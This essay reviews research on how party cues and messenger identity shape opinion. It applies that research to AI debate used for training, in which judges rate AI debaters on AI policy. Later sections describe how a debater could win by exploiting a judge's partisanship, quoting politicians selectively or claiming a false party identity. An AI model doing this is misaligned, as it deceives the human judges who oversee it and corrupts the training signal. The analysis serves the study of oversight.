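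The most important evidence on the other side comes from *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013). The researchers asked Americans about drilling for oil and gas and about the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the country as children. Participants read arguments for and against each policy, which other people had rated as strong or weak in earlier tests. The researchers also told some participants where the parties stood, describing the parties as either fairly close together or far apart.

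People tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party, when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their party even if it had the weaker argument, and they became more confident in their opinions. Halber's *Study: Voters are open to messages that go against their party doctrine* quotes the researchers as saying that "polarization intensifies the impact of party endorsements over substantive information".

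Besides naming the judge's party, a debater can therefore truthfully stress how bitterly the parties disagree. Cohen's students had effectively heard this too, since a split of 95% to 10% means the parties are very far apart.

Mullinix (2016) later varied both polarisation and how much an issue mattered to people personally, using a tax cut and an education bill called the Student Success Act. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), party endorsements, polarisation and the issue's importance all affected how much people supported the proposals and how strong they found the arguments. A cue that changes how strong an argument seems could be an early step towards stopping it from persuading people, much as the vaguer arguments in Cohen's Study 4 became less persuasive once Democrats opposed the programme.

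### A direct test of whether cues block arguments

Most of these experiments used one or two policies, so an unusual policy or a badly chosen argument could drive the result. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. More than 5,000 Americans took part in September 2021, all either Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden.

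For each issue, participants saw their own party leader's position (the cue), a message arguing against that position, both, or neither, and then gave their opinion on a seven-point scale. These are the four conditions needed for the equation above. The difference in opinion between message only and neither is the effect of the argument alone. The difference between both and cue only is the argument's effect on people who know their leader disagrees with it. If cues keep people from responding to arguments, the second difference should be smaller.

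One question was whether the military should be allowed to waterboard a suspected terrorist. According to Halber, some Trump voters read a message that cited a 2014 Senate report, according to which the CIA itself had concluded that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence. The message ended by arguing that America is better than torture. Trump voters who read it became less favourable to waterboarding, by a similar amount whether or not they had also learned that Trump supported it.

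The same held across issues and demographic groups. Leaders' positions moved opinion, often more than the messages did. But the researchers found no evidence that these cues made people less receptive to the messages. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them together. The researchers write that if party loyalty does interfere with how people weigh arguments, the interference is minor, uncommon or easy to avoid. Rand told Halber that he had believed the opposite before the experiment.

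Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results blind, and the results held under several additional checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely. But because they worked from the original experiment, their reproduction does not show that the finding would hold with other people, other messages or another pair of leaders.

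The design has two limits that matter for debate. Participants saw the leader's position without reasons, whereas politicians and friendly media usually give many reasons for it. Participants also probably knew some of the positions already. A Trump voter who remembers Trump's views on waterboarding has in effect seen the cue even in the message-only group, which would make the message's effects with and without the cue look more similar than they are. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the similarity, though, because the cues did change opinions, and they wouldn't have if everyone had already known the positions.

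### Information helps, but effort alone does not

Tappin and McKay ran two large experiments with American adults to test the theory that party cues work as shortcuts. They separately varied whether participants received facts about the policy and whether the conditions called for more mental effort. The facts weakened the influence of party cues, but effort by itself did not.

Earlier studies had trouble separating the effect of liking to think from the effect of knowing more, because the two tend to go together. The result also fits Cohen's experiments, where students followed their party even though they reported reading very carefully. The editorials in Study 4 suggest that people who think carefully have more time to work out why their party might be right.

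NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) cautions that information about a policy may reduce people's reliance on an explicit party label for more than one reason. Some people may use the details to judge the policy, while others use them to infer which side their group would take. A reader who learns that a bill would create a federal agency may think about whether the agency would work, or may simply recognise the kind of thing Democrats propose. The size of the effect also varied from issue to issue.

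*Endorsements vs. information* compared how endorsements and information affected people's intention to get vaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the question had become highly political. Partisan endorsers often lowered overall intention, and messages involving President Trump raised some people's intentions and lowered others'. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely divided people. A debater that names a politician can therefore damage its own case, especially if it is wrong about the judge's loyalties.

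### Real leaders and a real reform

Cohen invented both his welfare plans and the parties' positions on them. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, did not need to invent either, because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times. They could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one.

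Many Republicans followed Trump whether his position was liberal or conservative. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. A conservative who moves left because Trump did resembles Cohen's conservatives who supported the generous welfare plan. But Cohen's knowledgeable students conformed as much as the others, whereas Barber and Pope found more conformity among people who knew little. Barber and Pope's experiment supports the claim that cues move opinion, even against ideology, but it provides little evidence about blocking because it did not include competing arguments of any length.

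Actual votes in Congress also work as cues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports that when Hill and Huber (2019) told people how the parties had divided in a congressional vote, people shifted their own positions towards those of their party's politicians.

A welfare reform in Finland made it possible to study party cues outside a survey experiment. In September 2020, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, asked a panel of Finns about two policies without saying whether the government would pursue them. One was ending the "retirement tube", which let laid-off older workers draw earnings-related unemployment benefits until they retired. Left-wing voters had long opposed such a cut. The other was raising the age of compulsory schooling from 16 to 18, a more typical policy for a left-wing government.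 That December, the centre-left government decided to end the retirement tube, and parliament raised the schooling age. The researchers asked the same people about both policies again in February 2021.

Support for ending the retirement tube rose by 17 to 22 percentage points among voters of every government party except the Left Alliance, where it rose by six. On a four-point scale, government voters moved by about 0.4 points and opposition voters by about 0.13. The difference between the two groups' shifts was nearly the same for the schooling reform, at 0.26 points. Within each camp, voters on the left moved no differently from voters on the right. Workers aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose most from the cut, moved about as much as everyone else.

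This study shows partisans changing their minds about a real cut to benefits over five months in a country with many parties, but it is weaker evidence about why they did. The government both backed the reforms and argued for them, so the effect of the party cue can't be separated from the effect of the arguments. The second survey also told people that parliament had approved the reforms. Some may have accepted them because the decision was already made, as the smaller rise in support among opposition voters suggests. The researchers point out that two survey waves cannot show whether the groups were already moving apart before the reform.

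### How large the effects are

Because the studies used scales of different lengths, the table gives effects as a percentage of the scale's full range, where figures are available. It also includes one recent result for comparison, from *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, in which Americans read about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A source from their own party raised support by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a source from the other party.

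| Study | What the cue figure compares | Effect of the cue | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Study 1 | Own party for the plan or against it | 39% for liberals, 47% for conservatives | 6% and 5%, both towards the generous plan |
| Cohen, Study 2, liberals | Own party against the generous plan, or no party named | 26% | 24% with no party named |
| Cohen, Study 3, conservatives | Own party for the generous plan, or no party named | 33% | 29% with no party named |
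| Cohen, follow-up without quotations | Own party against the generous plan, or no party named | 19% | Not varied |
| Cohen, Study 4 | Own party against the job programme, or no party named | 22% | No clear difference between the two kinds of argument |
| Bullock | Different party positions | No larger than the content effect | At least as large as the cue effect |
| Tappin, Berinsky and Rand | Own leader's position shown or not | Often larger than the message effect | Similar with and without the cue |
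| *Partisanship overcomes framing* | Source from own party or the other party | 4% | Not comparable |
| Nemčok and colleagues | Change among government voters minus change among opposition voters | 9% for each reform | Mixed in with the cue |

Cohen's effects are several times larger than those from the broader samples. His students were strong partisans judging an invented plan with almost unanimous party support, so large effects are unsurprising. Very small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large difference stands out from the noise. I doubt a party label would move an ordinary judge by a third of the scale.

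The measured effects of content depend just as much on what the researchers chose to compare. Cohen's two plans differed more than any two real programmes do, while the messages about waterboarding or tariffs were only about a paragraph long. A longer or better message might have outweighed the cue. So there is no general answer to whether cues outweigh content. They often did in the experiments with the shortest arguments, but not in Bullock's, where people learned more about the policy.

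### Reconciling the welfare plans with the 24 issues

Cohen's paper and the experiment by Tappin and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both find that party cues move opinion and can outweigh policy content. They disagree only about whether cues stop people from responding to the content, and most of Cohen's evidence on that question is ambiguous.

Study 2 shows why. Liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.44 points without a cue, but the harsh plan by 1.80 with cues. The students given cues may have rated only the party and ignored the content. It is equally possible that the content kept its full 1.44-point effect while the cues moved the two ratings in opposite directions by a total of 3.24 points, since 1.44 − 3.24 = −1.80. Cohen left out the groups in which the party backed the plan its voters would expect, so the results can't distinguish between these readings. Study 3 has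 the same limitation because it also lacks those groups.

Only Study 1 paired every plan with every party position. If the party cue and the plan's content had affected students separately, liberals should have preferred the generous plan by about the same amount whichever party backed it. Instead, they preferred it by 1.20 points when Republicans backed the plans, and the preference slightly reversed when Democrats did. So the cue changed how the content affected students' preferences, at least in this sample. But part of the change came from the bonus students gave when a party took an unexpected position, which they could recognize only because they had noticed what the plan contained.

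The kind of content probably matters as well. Readers have to interpret a benefit of $250 a month for themselves, and Cohen argues that cues have most influence when the object is ambiguous in this way. A party's support can lead readers to see the benefit as encouraging work rather than as stingy. The waterboarding message left less to interpret because it stated both the evidence and the conclusion to draw from it. Cohen's readers also received their party's reasons in the first two studies, while readers of the 48 messages were told only the leader's position. A party that supplies its own interpretation could weaken an argument in a way that its name alone does not.

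Familiarity with an issue may also weaken party cues. Most Americans already have some view of the death penalty or border restrictions, so a cue can do less to shape how they understand these issues. The plans Cohen tested were new to everyone, as many AI policy proposals would be.

The findings on polarisation are harder to reconcile. Druckman and colleagues found that describing the parties as far apart made people discount strong arguments, yet Trump and Biden voters in 2021 still responded to arguments against their leader, even though the parties were very polarised. Perhaps people respond more to an explicit reminder of conflict than to the general climate, or the earlier result was specific to drilling and the DREAM Act. An experiment could test this by using a few dozen policies, some familiar and some new, and showing people a party's position alone, the position with the party's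 reasons, or neither. Each group would then read either a plain description or a full argument. If party cues stopped people from responding to arguments only when the policy was new and the party gave reasons, both Cohen's result and the later one would hold under their own conditions.

### What this means for a judge who reads long arguments

A debate gives its judge far more content than any of these experiments gave their participants, and the findings on information suggest that this should weaken the effect of a party label. A debate also has an opponent, which these studies lacked, who can challenge the kind of reinterpretation that Cohen observed. If a judge has begun to imagine that a job programme offers only menial work, the opponent can quote the part that describes the training.

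But the two debaters' arguments also offset each other. If they are about equally good, they mostly cancel out, and a small cue on one side can decide the verdict. Suppose that after an evenly matched debate, the ratings of judges from one party follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint of a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Half of the judges would side with each debater. A cue worth 4% of the scale, as in the geoengineering study, would shift the ratings 0.24 points toward one debater and raise that debater's share to 56%. A cue as strong as the one in Cohen's follow-up would shift them 1.13 points and raise the share to 77%.

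If the debater with the cue has arguments that are worse by three quarters of a point, it would win 31% of these judges without the cue, 37% with the small cue and 60% with the large one. The better arguments therefore still usually win against the small cue, but not against the large one. These figures assume that judges add the effect of the cue to the effect of the arguments, as the 24-issue experiment suggests they do, so a cue can change who wins without reducing the effect of the arguments.

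Even the small cue would matter in training, because a system that plays thousands of debates will learn to use a cue that wins 56% of otherwise even ones. A majority vote among judges from the same party makes the problem worse. If 101 such judges voted independently after the even debate, the debater with the small cue would win about 90% of the time.

Telling the judge to think harder is unlikely to help much, given what Tappin and McKay found. Asking her whether the party influenced her would be a poor check. Cohen's students named the policy's details as their reason, and in Study 4 they wrote editorials full of policy arguments that followed their party's line. A judge's written explanation could likewise discuss testing and compliance costs thoughtfully and never mention a party, even if the endorsement had decided her verdict. To find out whether it had, a developer would have to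 rerun the debate with the endorsement removed or reversed.

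## Experiments that vary who delivers the message

Most party-cue experiments print a party's position beside a policy. In a debate, the cue may instead come from a person, as when a debater quotes Josh Hawley in favour of AI licensing. A Republican judge may trust Hawley because he is a fellow Republican. The quotation may also impress judges of either party because people don't expect a Republican to argue for regulation.

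Let *g* be how much more persuasive a speaker is when he belongs to the listener's party rather than the rival one, and *u* how much he gains from arguing against his own side. Researchers often test both effects at once by sending a Republican to persuade other Republicans. To separate the effects, they also need Democrats in the audience. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat give the same speech for a policy that Democrats usually favour.

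| Listener | Republican speaker gains | Democratic speaker gains | Republican's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | *g* + *u* | 0 | *g* + *u* |
| Democrat | *u* | *g* | *u* − *g* |

If the two effects are equally strong in both parties, half the sum of the two advantages is *u* and half the difference is *g*.

### Speakers from the listener's own group

Statements that nobody disputes allow a clean test of shared identity, because no speaker can be arguing against their own side. *The source attribution effect*, by Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, reports four such studies with 2,182 people. In the week before the 2016 US presidential election, the researchers asked 623 American liberals and conservatives to rate 16 quotations on a seven-point scale. Half came from Democrats and half from Republicans, and the researchers chose lines that did not obviously belong to either party, such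 as Hillary Clinton's "American politics is always an open competition". Some participants saw the speaker's true party, some saw the name of a politician from the other party, and some saw no name.

People agreed more with a statement when it was attributed to someone from their own party and less when it was attributed to someone from the other party, whether or not the attribution was true. The effect was largest among strong supporters. Education made no difference, and neither did asking people to think carefully, which fits Tappin and McKay's finding that effort alone does not weaken a party cue.

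In the team's study of 554 atheists and 220 Christians, a Bible reference on sayings that both groups tended to accept lowered atheists' agreement from 4.85 to 4.47 and raised Christians' from 5.36 to 5.74. Each shift is about 6% of the scale. Christians also agreed more with lines from Greek philosophers when the researchers passed them off as scripture.

In Britain, Hanel and colleagues attributed statements of common values to the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, the Conservative leader Theresa May, or nobody. Corbyn's name made Labour supporters agree more with the statements and Conservative supporters agree less. May's name had no reliable effect compared with no name, perhaps because she was less divisive. The names changed how strongly people agreed, but average agreement stayed above the midpoint for every statement.

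An in-group speaker may also make people pay more attention to the argument. Hanel and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Mackie, Worth and Asuncion, in which psychology students read a case for abolishing the SAT, an American college admissions test. Strong arguments persuaded the students more than weak ones when the case came from a delegate of their own university, but the two were equally unpersuasive when it came from a delegate of another university. If judges behave this way, posing as one of their group would help a debater with good arguments more than one with poor arguments.

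In 2021 Sophia Pink, James Chu, James Druckman and colleagues tested party cues on COVID-19 vaccination, where more was at stake. They showed 1,480 Republicans endorsements of the vaccine from Republican leaders, including a video of Donald Trump, endorsements from Democrats, including a video of Joe Biden, or neutral material. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw the Republican endorsements reported intentions to vaccinate 5.7% higher than the neutral group and 7.0% higher than the group that saw Democrats. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021), Druckman says that respondents followed the Republican cues because "they would do what they were told". The experiment measured intentions, not vaccinations. It also did not separate *g* from *u*, because some of these Republicans may not have expected their leaders to promote the vaccine.

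Endorsers did not always persuade members of their own party. In April 2021, *Endorsements vs. information* tested endorsements on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements from Barack Obama and Biden lowered intentions to get vaccinated among Democrats as well as Republicans, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may have had weak ties to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a bad sign about the vaccine.

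### Speakers from the other side

Part of *g* may be distrust of a rival rather than trust in an ally. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) tested this with survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election. When John McCain or Barack Obama endorsed a policy, support fell among voters in the other party but did not rise among voters in the candidate's own. An endorsement by George W. Bush likewise repelled Democrats without persuading Republicans. Party labels did not repel people in this way.

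In the vaccine experiment, by contrast, Republicans responded more to their own party's endorsements than to the other party's. Their intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after Republican endorsements than after neutral material, and 7.0% higher than after Democratic endorsements, so the Democratic endorsements lowered intentions by only about 1.3%. The Democratic endorsements had a clearer negative effect on other measures, as Republicans who saw them held more negative attitudes to the vaccine than the neutral group and were less likely to say they would encourage others to get it. Barber and Pope had also found that Republicans followed Trump, so Nicholson's finding that leaders fail to persuade their own party does not hold generally.

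Partisanship can also put people off. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship?*, showed political social media posts to 803 American teenagers and 1,000 adults. Posts that readers disagreed with moved their opinions the opposite way, and so did openly partisan posts. Readers found partisan posts less credible, regardless of whether they agreed with the message. References to an established news source did not change opinions. A debater that sounds too much like a party activist might therefore lose credibility even with a judge who agrees with it.

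Hearing from the other party need not drive people apart, however. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, from Johns Hopkins University, reports that partisans consider the other side's position when they know their own party's view and evaluate the policy on a continuous scale. The first condition plausibly matters because a Republican who hears only that Democrats support a bill may guess that Republicans oppose it. The second may matter because someone deciding how many months of safety testing to require can move part of the way towards the other party's position, which a yes-or-no vote does not allow.

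Debaters can meet the first condition by reporting both parties' positions. The second is harder because a debate ends with the judge picking a winner. Asking her to name a length of testing instead might let her learn more from the out-group, but none of these studies tried that in a debate.

### Speakers who argue against their own side

In 2009 a rumour spread that Barack Obama's health reforms would make elderly patients face "death panels". *Rumors and Health Care Reform* reports Berinsky's May 2010 test of ways to correct the rumour, which involved 1,701 American adults. One group read no story, and another read only the rumour. Three more groups read the rumour followed by a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. One of these three then read a further denial from the Republican senator John Isakson, and another read one from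 the Democratic representative Earl Blumenauer.

The table gives the share of respondents who rejected the claim that the reforms required elderly patients to talk with officials about options including euthanasia. "Attentive readers" passed two checks of whether they were following instructions. Berinsky interviewed some respondents again about a week later.

| What people read | Everyone, at once | Attentive readers, at once | Interviewed twice, at once | Interviewed twice, a week later |
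|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 61% | 53% |

This experiment is only weak evidence that an unlikely messenger works best, though people often cite it as proof. In the full sample, adding the Republican's denial improved on the non-partisan correction by one point. Among attentive readers, the Republican did nine points better than the Democrat, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.147). After a week, people who had read the Republican's denial rejected the rumour about as often as people who had read nothing.

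The result for opinions of the reforms was firmer. Among attentive readers, 48% supported the reforms after reading the Republican's denial and 37% after reading the Democrat's, a significant difference. The Democrat's denial produced the lowest support of any condition, although he was defending his own party's law.

The two politicians used different words, but when Berinsky later asked 1,354 people to compare the quotations, he found no difference in how strongly they seemed to reject the rumour. Both men had helped to draft the provisions on end-of-life care, so they were similarly well informed. But this also means Isakson was defending his own work, which makes him an imperfect example of someone speaking against his interests. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* reports a second experiment with 1,000 people that October, using only the Republican correction. The correction reduced belief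 in the rumour at first, but the effect was no longer reliable a month later.

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs compared how well different messengers persuade people about climate change. Their 1,338 participants, recruited online, read a statement by James Inhofe, a Republican senator who dismissed the science. One group read nothing more. The others also read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans, with almost the same wording each time. According to The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), the Republican version persuaded Republicans and independents most. It moved their views on whether climate change is serious by up to 15% more than the scientists' version did. Democrats also agreed more with the science after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's.

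Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or roughly 65 in each group. By chance, Democrats also made up 47% of the people who read the Republican correction, compared with 36% to 39% of the other groups. Democrats already accept climate science more readily, so this imbalance could inflate the Republican correction's average across all participants, which makes comparisons within a party safer. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasted, because participants gave their opinions only once, straight after reading.

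Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, found a similar pattern with 1,850 people who read about climate change as a threat to the environment or to national security. Crediting the appeal to Republican leaders or military officials could make it more effective. The result for military officials suggests that a speaker can be persuasive on an unexpected subject without belonging to either party.

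The largest trial was a YouTube advertising campaign rather than a survey. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, made a 27-second advertisement from Fox News interviews in which Trump spoke in favour of COVID-19 vaccines. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from a pool that leaned towards Trump and had relatively low vaccination rates. About six million people saw it.

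The researchers estimate that the campaign produced 103 extra first doses in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. But the standard error was 79 doses, so the effect could be large or close to zero. Their one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, gave *p* = 0.097, and a conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.19. When they measured vaccination rates and weighted counties by population, the result was not significant even with a one-tailed test.

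The trial also cannot show that Trump himself made the difference, because the comparison counties saw no advertisement. An advertisement with a doctor urging people to get vaccinated might have worked as well. Larsen and colleagues found larger effects in counties where Trump's support was below the median of 69.4%, which does not fit well with the idea that his most loyal followers respond most. However, people in the most pro-Trump counties may have been harder to persuade about vaccines.

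### Why an unlikely messenger might persuade

Dissent from a party's position may persuade listeners because it is risky for the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Listeners may reason that a politician wouldn't take such a risk for something he didn't believe. In Calvert's model of biased advice, dissent can persuade even if the speaker risks nothing.

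Another explanation is surprise. The Monkey Cage suggests that a Republican who breaks with the party line may attract more attention. A reader who stops to find out why might take in an argument she would otherwise have skimmed. In UConn's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs mention both that such statements may harm the speaker and that they are surprising, but their experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

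The simplest explanation is that people more readily believe speakers from their own group. A Republican may persuade Republicans about climate change just because he is one of them. If so, we would expect Democrats to prefer hearing the same message from a Democrat.

| Experiment | If cost matters | If surprise prompts closer reading | If only in-group credit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats hear a Republican or a Democrat make the usual Democratic case | Republican persuades more | Republican persuades more, if the arguments are good | Democrat persuades more |
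| The Republican is either retiring or facing a hostile primary | More persuasive before a primary | Little difference, if both are equally unexpected | Little difference |
| The unlikely speaker gives weak arguments | Still gains | Gains little, or loses | Still gains among fellow Republicans |

The responses of Democratic listeners are the most useful evidence so far. Berinsky found that the Republican correction worked best for Democrats as well as Republicans, and concluded that people following their own leaders could not explain the result. His groups were too small to settle the point, but Benegal and Scruggs's main experiment supports the same conclusion. The bonus that Cohen's students gave to parties taking an unexpected side also supports it, though more tentatively.

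Benegal and Scruggs's pilot, with about 970 participants, allows a rough estimate of *g* and *u*. On a ten-point question about whether the climate is warming, Republicans averaged 7.61 after a Republican's correction and 6.51 after a Democrat's, an advantage of 1.10. Among Democrats the Republican's advantage was 0.25. That gives

*u* = (1.10 + 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.68 and *g* = (1.10 − 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.42.

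On whether human activity causes warming, the same calculation gives about 0.39 for *u* and 0.35 for *g*. Both effects seem to contribute, but only the first of these four estimates is clearly distinguishable from zero. The pilot also used politicians' real quotations, which differed in wording. If the Republican quotations were better, the calculation would count that as part of *u*. Democrats also already scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for any speaker to raise their scores.

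None of these experiments varied the political risk the speaker took, so they can't separate the effect of that risk from the effect of surprise. The stronger result among Berinsky's attentive readers doesn't favor closer reading over the other two explanations, because all three require people to notice who is speaking. A better test would keep the speaker's party and position fixed, vary his political risk and the quality of his arguments, and ask readers from both parties how surprised they were.

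### What an AI debater lacks, and whom it can quote

An AI debater belongs to no party, so it cannot lose a primary or old friends by breaking with one. If it writes "as a lifelong conservative, I support this licence", it claims both *g* and *u* without being entitled to either. The claim might still persuade a judge if surprise is what matters, since a false identity can surprise a judge as well as a true one. Later experiments that give chatbots a party identity bear on this more directly.

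The effect Berinsky observed fades with time, but that does little to protect a debate judge. She usually gives her verdict straight after reading, when the effect is strongest, whereas a voter may have forgotten the messenger by election day. Training would reward the debater for that verdict even if the judge changed her mind a week later.

A debater can, however, quote people who did suffer for what they said. Inglis's defeat is evidence that he meant his words, whoever repeats them. The judge still has to allow for how many Republicans the debater passed over before finding him, and to remember that a sincere speaker can be wrong. Isakson's denial showed readers that he was willing to contradict his party, but it was also informed, because he had helped write the provisions. A debater quoting him could also quote the provisions, which the judge can check without trusting either party.

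## Opinion on AI policy and the influence of parties

American parties had been divided over welfare, health reform and climate change for years before researchers attached politicians' names to policies on these issues. Licences for advanced AI have no such history of party division, so a judge may have no opinion about them and not know where her party stands. She might then rely on a party cue more, because she has little else to go on, or less, because her party sends no clear signal.

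### Why a new issue might strengthen the cue

In a March 2019 post on the London School of Economics' blog about American politics, Chong and Mullinix described an experiment on policies that people find easy or hard to identify as liberal or conservative. Supporters of both parties easily recognized cutting unemployment benefits as the conservative option. Democrats had most trouble saying whether sales taxes or income taxes were the more liberal way to raise revenue, and Republicans had similar trouble with preschool funding. Party cues influenced opinions less on the clear policy than on the ambiguous ones.

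Democrats adopted their party's position on the tax, whether for or against, until the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. Republicans followed their party on preschool until they learned which groups and values the policy served. Three policies are too few to prove that a policy's clarity made the difference, since taxes and unemployment benefits also differ in other ways. The effect of the added information is stronger evidence because the policy itself stayed the same.

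AI licensing looks more like the tax question than like unemployment benefits. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. When asked whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules or by copying the human brain, only 24% chose prediction, fewer than random guessing would produce.

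A licence can also fit either party's values. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early AI policy had no established party cues, so a bill's supporters could attach it to whichever existing policy area suited them, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". A debater can likewise present a licence as a national security measure to a Republican judge and as consumer protection to a Democratic judge. Cohen argued that party cues are strongest when a policy is open to interpretation in this way.

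Polls suggest that opinion is unsettled on federal pre-emption, under which Congress would stop states from passing their own AI laws. In mid-2025, 18% of voters supported a ban on state AI laws, 55% opposed it and 27% were unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*. That December, 35% of respondents to a Demand Progress (2025) poll sided with a bill described as one that "would prevent states from passing their own laws regulating artificial intelligence". Opinion had probably not shifted that much in six months, because the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* again found opponents ahead by three to one between those two polls. Both organisations campaign against pre-emption, so bias towards one side doesn't easily explain the difference either.

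Small changes in a poll's answer options also affect the results. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead.

### Whether caring about an issue protects a judge

Someone who cares about AI might be harder to sway. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* tested this idea in 2018 by asking 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Some weeks later, the researchers asked for their positions, scoring opposing the liberal position as −1, "don't know" as 0 and supporting it as 1. As in Barber and Pope's earlier experiment, some questions attributed a liberal position to Donald Trump, some attributed a conservative one to him, and some did not mention him.

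| Republicans who care about the issue | Shift after a liberal Trump cue | Shift after a conservative Trump cue |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.32 towards liberal | 0.06 towards conservative |
| Very much | 0.22 towards liberal | 0.18 towards conservative |

Cues that went against the party's usual ideology had less effect on people who cared more about the issue, while cues that agreed with it had more. The estimates are imprecise, and the ranges for the two levels of caring overlap in both columns. Even the Republicans who cared most moved by about a tenth of the scale when Trump went against conservative ideology.

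On AI, what a judge takes to be the party line depends on how she reads the proposal. A Republican who cares a great deal might resist Josh Hawley if she sees a licence as big government, and follow him more readily if she sees it as protecting children. High public concern doesn't show that individual judges are protected from party cues. Nearly eight in ten registered voters call AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), but the pattern in the 2018 study disappeared when the researchers replaced each person's own level of concern with the public's average.

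### What Democrats and Republicans want

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled from 24 to 28 September said AI in the United States was developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the start of June.

Other polls covered rules for AI. In one, AIPI asked about a government "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* AIPI also asked more broadly whether the industry needs guardrails to remain safe, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. A 2025 University of Maryland survey came closest to a debate, because respondents read background information and arguments for and against each policy (Program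 for Public Consultation, 2025).

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Star-Telegram, on an AIPI poll | Government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Tech.co, on an AIPI poll | The industry needs guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 |
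| Demand Progress, December 2025 | In favour of the bill to block state AI laws | 30% | 41% | 11 |
| University of Maryland, 2025 | Ban deepfakes in political advertisements | 78% | 83% | 5 |

Majorities of both parties want more control over AI on almost every question, but the parties still differ, and some coverage understates the gaps. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports almost no party gap in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens, two-thirds of whom thought the government had done too little about AI. But the center's own figure for Republicans is 53%, so everyone else must have averaged more than 70%.

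### Whether the gap has grown since 2023

Different samples and wording could alone explain the difference between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls, but Republicans might also have changed their minds over the summer of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and Republican voters may have followed him.

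Better evidence comes from polls that repeat the same question over time. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion continuously, found that Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Its author suggests that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. Chong and Mullinix describe the same pattern in concern about the budget deficit, which worries voters mainly when the other party holds the White House.

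Trust in regulators fits this pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. In an earlier Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so, compared with 44% of all adults. The share of all voters without confidence in federal regulation of AI has stayed close to 63% since 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Both findings can be true if Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it.

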